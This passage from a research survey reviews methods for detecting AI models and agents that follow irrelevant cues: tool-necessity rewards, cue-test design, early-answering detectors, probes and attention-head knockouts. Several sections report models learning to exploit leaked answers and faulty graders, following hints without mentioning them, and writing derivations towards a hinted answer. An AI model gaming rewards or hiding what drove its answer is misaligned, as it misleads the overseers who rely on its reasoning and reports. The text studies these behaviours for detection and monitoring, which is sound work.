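To remove the shortcut, Yang and colleagues added a reward they called the tool-necessity reward. During training, GPT-5 Nano classified each tool call as necessary or unnecessary, based on the question, the tool's name and its input. Each unnecessary call reduced the agent's reward by 0.5. If the penalties are simply added to the reward for the answer, one unnecessary call halves the reward for a correct answer and two cancel it. The tool-necessity reward brought tag-driven calls close to zero in all the conditions tested, with accuracy as good as or better than that of the agent trained without tags. The test counted tool calls directly, so this reduction was not measured using GPT-5 Nano's classifications.

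The training depends on the judge, whose instructions define a call as necessary only if a competent model could not answer correctly without the tool, and rule out calls for simple arithmetic or double-checking. A judge with one fixed idea of competence could discourage a weaker agent from making calls it needs. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) instead measured need separately for each model. They had it attempt every question ten times without tools, and counted the tool as necessary if it failed even once. By this standard, Qwen3-8B needed a calculator for 14% of 4,000 arithmetic problems and Llama-3.2-3B for 52%. The judge may also respond to the tag if the question it reads includes it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may be biased and describe it as a practical choice, not a definitive standard.

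A fixed penalty for every tool call requires no judge. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, found that when they rewarded only final answers, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls per problem. They then trained it further with a penalty of 0.05 per call on correct answers. In the final evaluation on three sets of mathematics problems, this reduced the average from 5.1 rounds to 1.7, while average accuracy fell by about one point. But a fixed penalty also applies to useful calls, and accuracy on one set of competition problems fell from 40.0% to 35.8%. They did not test whether the penalty weakens a response to a particular cue.

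### Running the test on another agent

The same design works for an agent whose cue is unknown, with some additions:

1. Choose candidate cues. With access to the training data, the investigator can calculate how often each surface feature accompanied a rewarded call and start with the strongest correlations. The 80% figure is too uncertain to justify ignoring weaker ones. Features whose meaning suggests the tool deserve priority. The interface may contain cues too, and Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, make minimal changes to an agent's interface to distinguish real tool use from memorised patterns.

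2. Check that each candidate is irrelevant. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, offered five models two email tools that did the same job. When one tool's "to" field became "recipient_id", the models chose that tool only 1–10% of the time. With "receiver" the figure was 35–51%. The first change suggests that the tool wants an identification number instead of an email address, so avoiding it may be sensible.

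3. Select held-out tasks, meaning tasks that the agent did not meet in training. Some should need the tool and some should not. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, provide 18 environments with a clear boundary between the two. Repeated attempts without tools, as in the study by Cheng and colleagues, show which tasks this particular agent can do unaided.

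4. Cross the cues with the tasks. Each task should appear without a cue, with the suspected cue, with a cue that suggests a different tool, and with a neutral label of similar length. The order of the tools must stay the same within a pair and vary between pairs. In one of Yin's follow-up experiments, the agent inspected the key first in 9 of 12 sessions when the inspection tool headed the list and in 1 of 12 when the opening tool did.

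5. Set the sample size before looking at results. A formula from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level:

   pairs = 7.85 × V / d²

Here d is the smallest effect worth detecting and V is the variance of the differences within pairs. If 10% of pairs flip and d is 5 points, V is 0.10 − 0.05² = 0.0975 and the test needs about 306 pairs. Halving d to 2.5 points raises this to about 1,250. A few dozen pairs would be enough to detect an effect as large as that of the web-index tag.

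6. Record each call that the agent proposes, each call that the software carries out, and the final answer. In another experiment by Yin, the agent asked to inspect two keys at once in 12 of 48 sessions. The software rejected these requests and ended the sessions, so a log of completed inspections would have contained none.

7. Decide in advance what counts as no effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, and equivalence bounds fixed beforehand. If the investigator considers effects under 2 points unimportant, the whole confidence interval should lie between −2 and +2 before they conclude that the cue has no effect of practical importance.

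An investigator who can retrain the agent should also train it with the cue on several random seeds, and with the same cue shuffled across tasks on several more. Without those runs, matched prompts can show that a cue changes the agent's actions, but not that this training taught the agent to follow it.

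## Checking whether the model skipped its reasoning

A cue effect shows that the cue changed the answer, but not how. Suppose a prompt contains a maths problem and a professor's wrong answer to it, and the model gives the professor's answer. The model may have copied that answer and written steps that seem to lead to it. Or it may have solved the problem, noticed the disagreement and deferred to the professor. The cue effect is the same in both cases, but the model skipped its reasoning only in the first.

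To check whether a model skipped its reasoning, an investigator can test whether its answer depends on the steps in its written reasoning, or chain of thought. Reading the steps isn't enough, because a model can write plausible steps towards an answer it has already chosen.

### Cutting the reasoning short

The usual test is early answering:

1. Let the model write its full reasoning and its answer.
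2. Cut the reasoning at several points, for example after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the text.
3. At each cut, add the markers that close the reasoning and open the answer, so that the model has to answer at once.
4. Find the point at which the answer settles.

*The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) defines that point as the first cut where the final answer ranks top among the options and stays top at every later cut. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images as well as text, showed early commitment in 33.8% of the multiple-choice questions it got wrong, meaning it had settled on the wrong option by the midpoint.

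In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) turned early answering into a detector called TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), which is unrelated to the 2026 TRACE paper on rewards for tool use. TRACE records the average reward for answers forced at each cut and takes the area under the curve. If forced answers earn the reward 10%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 90% of the time at the five cuts, the area is about 0.33. If they earn it 90% of the time at every cut, the area is 0.9, which suggests that the model didn't need its reasoning to get the reward.

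To test TRACE, the researchers used reinforcement learning on maths problems that gave away the answer as a problem number. They scored detectors with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged responses that really are shortcuts) with recall (the share of shortcuts that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1.0, while a much larger model that read the reasoning levelled off near 0.7. The length of the reasoning didn't help detect the shortcut, because it changed in much the same way in models trained with and without the leaked answers.

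TRACE flags a response if its area exceeds the model's average before reinforcement learning, so it needs no labelled examples of shortcuts. A model that improves without using a shortcut may also start answering earlier, though in these experiments the area stayed flat for models trained without a loophole.

The area can be large even when the answer didn't settle early. In another experiment, the grader accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. The model learned to reason normally and put a minus sign in front of its result. A forced answer of −7 and a final answer of −48 would both earn the reward, so the area would be large even if the number still depended on the reasoning.

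### Measuring commitment without a grader

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, measure how settled an answer is without grading it. They tested their method, ConfLens, on maths problems and on questions about what a piece of code does, in three settings:

- **Professor's hint:** The prompt began "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is", followed by the correct answer. The models had no special training for this setting.
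- **Hidden answer:** In maths, the correct answer appeared as the question's number. In the code tasks, it stood at the start of the prompt without explanation. Reinforcement learning taught the models to use it.
- **Faulty grader:** The prompts were normal, but during training the grader also accepted any multiple of 5 in maths and any answer containing a "2" in the code tasks.

After each reasoning step, ConfLens forces an answer and looks at the probabilities of all the possible first tokens. Its score is their negative entropy:

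C = Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i. If four tokens are equally likely, C is −1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, C is −0.17. Higher scores mean greater certainty, and the area under the curve of these scores summarises how early the model's prediction became certain.

This needs one calculation per cut, whereas TRACE samples several answers. But the score covers only the first token, so a model can look committed when it gives a high probability to an answer beginning with 1 but the rest of the answer is still unsettled. The score also ignores which answer is most likely, so a model that strongly favours one answer early on and a different one later can look committed too.

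Zhang and colleagues compared ConfLens with TRACE and with GPT-4o, which read the responses and judged whether they relied on a shortcut. They report F1 and AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen shortcut response above a randomly chosen faithful one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o gave only verdicts, so it has no AUROC. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B:

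| Task and setting | AUROC: TRACE | AUROC: ConfLens | F1: GPT-4o | F1: TRACE | F1: ConfLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, professor's hint | 0.702 | 0.784 | 0.641 | 0.658 | 0.732 |
| Maths, hidden answer | 0.923 | 0.874 | 0.622 | 0.902 | 0.904 |
| Maths, faulty grader | 0.941 | 0.928 | 0.602 | 0.908 | 0.906 |
| Code, professor's hint | 0.601 | 0.637 | 0.627 | 0.626 | 0.633 |
| Code, hidden answer | 0.708 | 0.774 | 0.384 | 0.658 | 0.748 |
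| Code, faulty grader | 0.759 | 0.773 | 0.522 | 0.738 | 0.796 |

GPT-4o took 0.18 seconds per question. ConfLens took 0.35 seconds on maths and 0.21 on code, while TRACE took 3.82 and 3.71. Across the three models tested, ConfLens was about 11 to 18 times faster than TRACE.

TRACE separated the hidden-answer maths responses better than ConfLens in all three models, although the AUROCs for Llama-3.2-3B were close, at 0.952 and 0.944. TRACE's advantage on that model was larger after a threshold was applied, with an F1 of 0.937 against 0.890. On code, ConfLens had the higher AUROC in every comparison, by 3.6 points on average.

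The paper gives two AUROCs for ConfLens with the faulty maths grader, 0.928 in the main comparison and 0.904 in an earlier one. The 0.904 is probably the mistake, because the overall average gain of 2.3 points matches 0.928 and another model's result is also 0.904. TRACE is ahead with either figure. TRACE's three maths AUROCs for Qwen2.5-3B are identical to those for another measure, the share of forced answers that agree with each other. The two measures differ on code, so one set of maths figures may be a copying error.

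If half the responses were shortcuts, a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 score of 0.67, which is higher than GPT-4o's in every setting. GPT-4o was at a disadvantage because its instructions included the response but not the question, which contained the hint. TRACE and ConfLens used thresholds tuned on labelled examples, which an investigator looking for an unknown shortcut wouldn't have.

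Zhang and colleagues also tried simpler measures of confidence. The probability of the correct answer worked very well for the hidden answer in maths, with an AUROC of 0.947, but its AUROC was 0.100 with the faulty grader, where shortcuts lead to wrong answers. The models' own confidence ratings were unreliable and were usually lower for shortcut responses than for faithful ones.

### Which responses count as shortcuts?

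All these scores depend on how responses are labelled. In the two hint settings, Zhang and colleagues count a response as a shortcut if the model is right with the hint and wrong without it. This misses cases where the model used the hint but could have solved the problem without it, because the model is right both times.

Chance can also produce wrong labels when the model attempts each version of a problem only once. Suppose a model solves one kind of problem 60% of the time. If it ignores the hint, the rule still labels 40% of its correct hinted answers as shortcuts, because the separate attempt without the hint fails 40% of the time. If it copies the hint every time, the rule labels the same share as shortcuts. The labels therefore reflect the difficulty of the problem as well as any use of the hint.

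In one of the paper's own examples, the task is to find how many of 93 students take only maths, and the hinted response correctly works out 39. Without the hint, the model works out 39 again but then switches to 28 as a better fit for "typical problem constraints". The rule labels the hinted response a shortcut, although its steps lead to the right answer and the model could evidently carry them out.

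In the faulty-grader setting, a response is a shortcut if it passes the faulty grader but fails a correct one. The prompt contains no cue, and the model may do most of the reasoning needed for the correct answer. In the printed example, it correctly finds the two terms of a sum, 1 and 15, then answers 15 instead of 16. That looks more like reasoning towards a wrong goal than skipping the reasoning.

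Wang, Joshi and colleagues tested for reliance on hints more strictly by supplying a wrong hint and checking whether the model failed. An investigator can go further by running each version several times and counting only the answers that match the wrong hint, as with the robots' shortcut rate.

Early answering can then show whether the model used the general procedure at all. If the model gives the hinted answer at the first cut and never changes it, it probably skipped the work. If it gives the correct answer halfway through and switches to the hinted one by the end, it solved the problem and then deferred to the hint.

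### When an early answer is innocent

A model that can multiply 7 by 8 in one step will give 56 wherever its reasoning is cut off, with or without a cue, so early commitment on an easy question shows only that the model didn't need written reasoning to answer it.

A model can also stick with its initial answer despite reasoning at length on hard questions that contain no planted cue. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a forecasting model's immediate answer matched its usual answer after reasoning on 67% of test questions, and reasoning improved its performance by only 1.9 percentage points. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), a model recommended walking in 194 of the 204 responses that chose either walking or driving, although driving was correct. Letting it reason for up to 4,096 tokens hardly helped.

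The useful measure is therefore the change in when the answer settles between matched prompts with and without the cue. If the answer settles after 80% of the reasoning without the cue and at 0% with it, the cue has probably replaced some of the reasoning. If it settles at 0% both times, this test can't show whether the cue had any effect.

A correct hint can still cause a false alarm, a problem that a wrong hint avoids. A model that has to answer before it has reasoned may sensibly use the hint, because it has little other information. Given time to reason, it might work out the same answer properly, and its curve would then look like that of a model that copied the hint. This may be one reason TRACE and ConfLens did worse with the professor's hint than with the hidden answer.

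### Training models to skip steps

Controlled training experiments can show when a model learns to ignore what it writes. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small networks to predict the next token in sums such as

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The arithmetic is modulo 97, so −1 becomes 96. The researchers randomly corrupted some problems and some intermediate steps, but kept the final answers correct. To test a trained network, they replaced the 18 with a random number and checked whether the answer changed.

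With no corruption, the network relied on the written step. With 1% of problems and 10% of steps corrupted, it went through three phases. In the first, it calculated the answer from the written step and was right about 90% of the time. In the second, it spread its probability almost evenly over all possible answers whenever the step was inconsistent with the problem. In the third, it ignored the step, worked from the original problem and was right about 99% of the time. The timing of these phases and the phase a network ended in varied with the random seed.

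In its final phase, the network skipped its written reasoning but still did the calculation, performing two operations internally instead of one. An answer that doesn't depend on the written steps can therefore still come from a general procedure.

The researchers also planted a shortcut in problems of the form (a − b) × c, this time modulo 38. They chose the cases where c was 0, 2 or 19, reasoning that the answer would very often be 0. Changing the written step altered the answer less often on these problems than on the full test set, which they interpret as the model skipping its reasoning more often.

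But some of this difference comes from the arithmetic. When c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever the written step contains, and when c is 19, a random change to the step leaves the answer unchanged half the time. A network that followed its written steps perfectly would give the same answer in about 52% of these cases, compared with 8% over all values of c. The choice of 2 is also odd, because the answer is 0 only about 5% of the time when c is 2. This part of the study is therefore weak evidence that shortcuts cause skipping.

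Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) give a clearer example in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. They trained small networks to evaluate nested expressions, keeping only the last digit of each number. In one design, the task was to work out a value z, square it twice and add another number. During training, the researchers chose the added number so that the answer was always z, which the network could copy from its earlier work. When they changed the added number, the network got 7.0% of answers right and answered z 92.7% of the time.

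They tested six such designs, each with 300 familiar expressions and 300 that broke the planted pattern. Accuracy was at least 99.7% on the familiar expressions and between 0.3% and 14.7% on the others. The networks gave the answer predicted by the planted signal for 70% to 99% of the pattern-breaking expressions, so most of the errors were not random. They also trained networks that could see only the current sub-problem, which hid the signal. These networks got at least 86% of the pattern-breaking expressions right.

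In these experiments, the cue was in the network's own written reasoning. In one design, it was whether the answer came at an odd or even position in the text. Adding or removing words in the prompt might never reveal such a cue. The investigator has to find tasks where the written text would suggest one answer and the correct calculation would give another.

Some models reason without writing out their steps. COCONUT (chain of continuous thought) feeds a model's internal state back into it instead of turning that state into a word. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions where C was correct 75% of the time. In a test where all the options were equally likely to be correct, about 70% of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with about 30% after training on the original questions.

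They also trained the model on open questions, each with a passage containing a lot of information related to the correct answer. In testing, accuracy was close to 100% when the passage favoured the correct answer, almost zero when it favoured a wrong one and 13% with no passage. A model trained without such passages scored just over 60% in all three conditions. The low accuracy without a passage suggests that training with the passages had damaged the general procedure or prevented the model from learning it, and that the model therefore had little of it to skip.

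The researchers swapped hidden steps between questions to test whether the steps affected the answers. Across four models, this changed 8% to 23% of answers, while swapping written reasoning changed 53% to 75%. The hidden steps therefore had less influence, although swapped text may have a large effect simply because it states the answer to another question.

The study doesn't establish that hidden reasoning causes more shortcuts than written reasoning. Errors that followed the misleading passage rose from 20% after the first round of training, which used written reasoning, to nearly 100% from the second round onwards, when hidden steps began to replace it. But by then the model had also trained longer on the passages. A fair comparison would require training another model for just as long with written reasoning throughout.

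### What models write about hints

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that cues in a prompt could change a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. The models of that time were not trained to reason at length before answering. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that newer reasoning models also often failed to mention hints they had used.

More recent results depend on whether one checks the reasoning or the final answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) searched the output of 12 reasoning models for words that acknowledged a hint. It found them in the reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in the final answer only 28.6% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Someone who sees only the final answers would therefore miss most acknowledgements. A keyword search can also count a hint that the model mentions and then rejects, so an acknowledgement doesn't show that the hint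 decided the answer.

In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They gave each model 60 hard science questions that it had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts without a hint, this time with a wrong answer as the hint. This design avoids the main weakness of labelling responses by whether the model fails without the hint, because the model has already shown that it can often solve the problem.

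All 11 models chose a wrong answer more often when a simple hint, such as an answer in a tag, pointed to it than when there was no hint. The rate of following a hint without mentioning it exceeded this no-hint rate by 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and by 38 for GPT-5.5. The models that followed hints most often were not the ones that most often failed to mention them.

When models had to calculate the hinted answer, for instance by solving an arithmetic expression, the rate at which they followed hints without mentioning them fell close to the baseline for most models. GPT-5.5 was 5 points above it. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints but almost always mentioned them. A model may follow fewer complicated hints because it can't work them out, or because reasoning makes it less likely to accept them. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

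Dhoot and colleagues also used simple hints to test the open model OLMo-3 at different stages of its training. It followed hints most often after learning from example answers, but it also disclosed them most readily then. It often derived the correct answer, noted the conflict with the hint and wrote that it was giving in. After training on preferred responses, it followed fewer hints but concealed more of them, sometimes by writing a derivation that led to the hinted answer. The final stage, reinforcement learning, reduced hint-following further but did not increase disclosure. These results come from one model family, and other training methods may have different effects.

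Some recent models can do a lot without visible reasoning. Dhoot and colleagues measured how accurately each model worked out complicated hints with and without reasoning first. When the hint was a multi-digit multiplication, reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy by at most 12 percentage points and GPT-5.5's by 44 to 56, while most of the other models depended heavily on it. Most models could solve the logic puzzles in a single step, but GPT-OSS-120B needed to write out its reasoning.

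The models usually mentioned these hints even when they could have worked them out silently. For every combination of model and type of complicated hint, the model followed the hint without mentioning it at most 30% of the time. The task did not require models to mention the hints, so further training could remove this behaviour.

One model may thus answer a long multiplication immediately by copying a cue, while another may calculate the answer without writing out the steps. Telling which happened may require looking inside the network, for example at the attention heads that carry information from a hint to the answer.

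## Probing for the cue and for the general procedure

A probe tests what information the network holds before it answers, which can help to tell whether the model copied a cue or worked out the answer silently. The investigator needs one probe for the cue and another for the result of the general procedure. In the refund agent, the cue probe would test for the footer, and the procedure probe would test for the outcome of the date comparison, either "too old" or "recent enough".

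Finding the footer in the agent's activations is weak evidence of a shortcut, because a network that processes the whole message will often encode the footer whether or not it affects the decision. Probing for the general procedure helps test the harder part of the definition, that this procedure did not decide the case. Suppose the agent approves a 90-day-old purchase with the footer. If its activations still encode "too old", the agent probably compared the dates and something overrode the result. If they encode "too old" only when the footer is missing, the agent probably skipped the comparison. A probe for the purchase date wouldn't distinguish these cases, because the date is part of the input and may be readable even if the agent never compares it.

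### Training and checking a probe

A linear probe takes the activations h from one layer, at one position in the text, and turns them into a probability:

P(too old | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w is a list of weights, one per activation, b is a constant, and w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. If w·h + b is 0, the probability is 50%, and if it is 2, the probability is 88%. Training the probe adjusts w and b to fit labelled examples and leaves the agent's own network unchanged.

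Most researchers also regularise the probe by penalising large weights. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) finds that probes without this penalty tend to rely on features that the network doesn't use. In any finite sample, even an irrelevant direction in the activations correlates slightly with the label, and an unpenalised probe can use that correlation.

A fair test of a probe needs several precautions:

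1. Cross the cue with the task. If most messages with the footer concern recent purchases, a probe for "too old" can succeed by detecting the footer.
2. Hold out whole groups. All versions of one message should be in the training set or all in the test set. Otherwise the probe can recognise the message and recall its label.
3. Shuffle the labels between groups and repeat the whole process, including the choice of layer. The average score should fall to about chance. A much higher score suggests that information about the test labels is leaking into training or that the shuffling left some pattern intact.
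4. Train another probe on the raw input. If it does nearly as well, the original probe may be doing the calculation itself.
5. Train the procedure probe on inputs without the cue and test it on inputs with the cue. If accuracy falls, train a new probe on inputs with the cue, because the network may have stored the same result in a different form.

Even then, a probe's failure to find information doesn't prove that the network lacks it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that a linear probe can miss information that a more flexible one would find. But a more flexible probe is also better able to do the calculation itself, rather than detect it in the network.

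### Information that the network doesn't use

The main limit of probing is that a network need not use the information that a probe can read from it. Some of that information may be left over from earlier processing (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found both this mismatch and its reverse in networks that count objects in images. In the middle layers, activations at the objects' positions influenced the network's answer even though probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the same positions, but the activations there no longer influenced the answer.

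Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer falsely and compared what a truth probe reads from its activations with what affects its answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many simpler features. They ranked these features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and again by how much a small change to each one affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists.

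Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing 16 random ones changed 1%. This comparison favoured the shared features, because the researchers chose them partly for their influence on the output. The gap was also narrower, at 12.2% against 8.5%, when they ranked features on half the statements and tested on the rest. Still, the small overlap between the lists is a good reason not to assume that a probe's weights show what drives the answer.

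### DECOY: predicting the effect of an irrelevant detail

Mishra and colleagues asked whether a network's activations reveal, before it answers, that an irrelevant detail will affect its confidence. Their benchmark, DECOY, has 155 families of physics problems, with four versions of each problem that differ in one detail. A computer algebra program certifies that the detail cannot change the answer. In one family, the problem is to calculate an object's kinetic energy, and the text also mentions the laboratory's floor area. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answered 36 J whether the area was 10, 20, 40 or 80 m², but its probability for that answer was about 64% lower at 80 m² than at 10 m².

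Of the 155 families, 35 vary an irrelevant quantity like the floor area and 105 vary a distractor in the same units as the answer. The other 15 restate the relevant quantity in different units, such as 200 W as 0.2 kW. The measure of sensitivity is the largest drop in the log-probability of the correct answer, compared with a fixed base version:

S = max over versions j of [log P(correct | base) − log P(correct | j)]

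The researchers called a family sensitive if S was at least 0.5 nats, which means the probability fell by a factor of at least 1.65. They set this threshold before training any probes. Of the 140 families in the main analysis, 70 (50.0%) were sensitive for Qwen and 32 (22.9%) for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Only 25 were sensitive for both, so sensitivity depends on the model as well as the problem.

The largest drops came from distractors close to the right answer. In one family, the answer is a torque of 6.928 N·m and the distractor is another system's torque. Changing the distractor from 3.5 to 6.9 gave a drop of 10.03 nats. However, Qwen assigned the exact correct answer a probability of only about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ to begin with, and answered wrongly in all four versions. Its closest answer, 6.84, came in the version with the 10-nat drop. A large S can therefore describe a change between two probabilities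 that are both too small to affect what the model writes.

The main probe used activations from layer 18 of Qwen's 28, at the last token of the prompt, averaged over the four versions. Mishra and colleagues trained it on 134 families, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for all 135 families in the panel. Its AUROC was 0.760, where 0.5 is chance.

A classifier based on output entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token, scored 0.727. The 95% interval for the difference between the sensitivity probe and this classifier ran from −0.074 to 0.141, so the study doesn't show that reading the activations is better than using entropy, which is much easier to compute. A probe trained to predict whether Qwen would answer correctly predicted sensitivity slightly better than either, scoring 0.766. Much of what the sensitivity probe detects may therefore be difficulty,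 although the probe still scored 0.738 after the researchers removed the part that the correctness probe explained.

Other checks give more reason for caution. Mishra and colleagues chose layer 18 because it gave the best score, and they did not adjust the interval for that choice. They held out whole families, but 71% of families may share a template with another. When they held out whole areas of physics, the probe scored 0.750, but it also averaged 0.734 with shuffled labels. They conclude that they haven't shown the probe works in new areas. The shuffled score should have been near 0.5, so something in that test apparently let the probe predict labels that should have carried no information.

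### Why the cue-value probe failed

Another probe, used to detect which value of the detail a prompt contained, scored 0.532, close to chance. The sensitivity probe could still succeed because its task was different. All four versions of a problem have the same sensitivity label, so that probe can use anything vulnerable problems have in common, such as their type or difficulty. Averaging the versions also removes much of the difference between values.

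The cue-value probe has to detect that difference between prompts that are otherwise almost identical. The values also mean different things in different families, such as floor areas in one and torques in another, so a single set of weights may not fit them all.

Mishra and colleagues take the low score as confirmation that the sensitivity label reflects the model's behaviour. Despite the low score, the value must have influenced Qwen's computation somewhere, because the probability of the answer changed with the value. Failing to read a suspected cue from one layer and position therefore doesn't rule it out.

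### Knocking out four attention heads

To look for a cause, Mishra and colleagues disabled four attention heads in layer 16 of Qwen. An attention head is a component that moves information between positions in the text, for example from a hint to the answer. They tested 20 strongly sensitive families with same-unit distractors and calculated

recovery = (S before − S after) / S before

A recovery of 1 means that the drop has disappeared. The average recovery was 1.870, so a drop of 2 nats would become 2 × (1 − 1.870) = −1.74. The negative sign means that the model is now more confident in the correct answer when the distractor changes from its base value. The knockout therefore reversed the effect of the detail, and the reversed difference was on average 87% as large as the original drop. Yet these families would now count as stable, because S measures only drops. Capping each family's recovery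 at 1 gives an average of 0.969, which confirms that the drop disappeared in nearly every family but hides the reversal.

The controls make general damage an unlikely explanation. Random changes of the same size gave a recovery of only 0.021, and accuracy on 40 other families changed only from 70.0% to 71.3%. Head 11 alone gave a recovery of 1.848, while disabling it one layer later had almost no effect. But replacing activations with ones from a stable family that also contained a distractor gave a recovery of 0.590, so part of the effect isn't specific to sensitive problems.

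The result also has a narrow range. The same heads mattered in families with an irrelevant quantity, but recovery was below 0.35 in four of the five families tested with changed units. The method had no reliable effect in Llama or in a DeepSeek reasoning model. Adding the sensitivity probe's direction to the activations of 30 stable families made only 37% of them sensitive, even at twice the probe's own scale, so the direction that best predicts sensitivity is only part of what produces it.

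DECOY measures changes in Qwen's confidence, some of them on problems that Qwen gets wrong in every version, so it doesn't establish that Qwen skips a working procedure. To test for skipping, an investigator would also need a probe for an intermediate result, such as the square of the speed in the kinetic-energy problem.

### Reading a plan in a Sokoban agent

Games offer a clearer target for a procedure probe, because researchers can check a plan against the moves that follow. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box back, so a careless push can make the level unsolvable. The agent had no built-in planner or model of the game. Its network had three layers that ran three times, in passes called ticks, before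 each move.

The network has 32 activations per layer for each square of the board. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict from these activations the direction from which the agent would next enter each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from a separate set of levels. These probes did far better than probes that saw only the board, so the network had already done much of the computation needed to predict the agent's future moves.

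Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew over successive ticks, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and several could grow at once. In some levels the agent began with an obvious but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the probes predicted its later moves better. During training, the agent began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once the probes could decode its plans well.

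To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They call these "shortcut" levels, where "shortcut" just means a shorter route. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

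| What the intervention redirected | Probe's weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The path of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The ranges cover the three layers. Results with random weights varied widely between attempts, but the probe's weights did better on average in every layer. Changing the plan inside the network changed a whole sequence of moves in the predicted way, which is much stronger evidence than the probe scores alone.

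Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues studied a similar network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). They found individual channels, each a grid of activations covering the board, that store the planned direction of movement. Clearing the stored values of 37 such channels lowered the share of levels solved by 41.3%, while clearing 37 others lowered it by 10.5%. Altering the channels for the agent's path changed its next move as intended in 53.2% of trials, compared with 20.7% when the intervention used a probe. The probes had also given weight to channels that only correlated with the plan.

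Taufeeque and colleagues also traced the connections that extend a route one square at a time and erase it when it meets an obstacle. When they strengthened these connections by a factor of 1.4, an agent trained on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 level. An agent that relied on memorised layouts would be unlikely to solve a level so much larger than its training boards.

Neither study planted a misleading cue. To test for a shortcut, an experimenter could colour a floor tile so that it predicted the best first push in training, then vary the colour independently of the layout in new levels. If the agent skipped planning when the coloured tile was present, no route would form. If it planned but followed the colour anyway, the probe would still show the correct route.

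### Exposure to a cue and use of it

How strongly an agent encodes a cue may reflect how it uses the cue more than how often it has seen it. In *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Liu and Borisyuk (2024) trained agents to reach a hidden goal in a maze. A pink wall blocked a shorter route but was missing in some episodes. "Shortcut" again means a shorter route, and the pink wall is relevant information because the agent has to go the long way when it is present.

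The researchers varied the probability that the short route was open. For each unit in the network's memory layer, they then compared average activity across the maze in 50 episodes with the wall and 50 without it. A large difference meant the unit was sensitive to the wall.

Early in training, agents that saw the wall more often encoded it more strongly, but by the end the order had reversed. Agents trained with the short route open 80% of the time saw the wall in only 20% of episodes, yet they encoded it more strongly than agents trained with the route open 10% of the time, which saw it in 90% of episodes. The first group used the route almost whenever it was open, while the second used it only about half the time it was open. Liu and Borisyuk conclude that exposure helps an encoding to form and that using the landmark to navigate strengthens it more.

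Differences in movement could also explain this result. An agent that uses the short route moves differently when the wall is missing, so its activity would differ between the two sets of episodes even if it encoded the wall no more strongly. The researchers controlled for this in a separate analysis of planned routes by feeding the same recorded actions to all the agents. The networks still learned to distinguish journeys towards the short route from journeys towards the long one. However, the researchers did not apply this control when measuring sensitivity to the wall, and they did not disable the sensitive units to see whether navigation suffered.

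The reversal is a reason to probe copies of an agent saved at different points in training. Early on, a probe may easily detect a cue that is common in the training data, even if that cue has little effect on the agent's behaviour. A rarer cue may become easier to detect later, once the agent relies on it.

### General procedures or many local rules?

All this assumes that the network has a general procedure. Some researchers instead hold the "bag of heuristics" view, which is that networks mostly combine many simple rules that each work only in certain cases.

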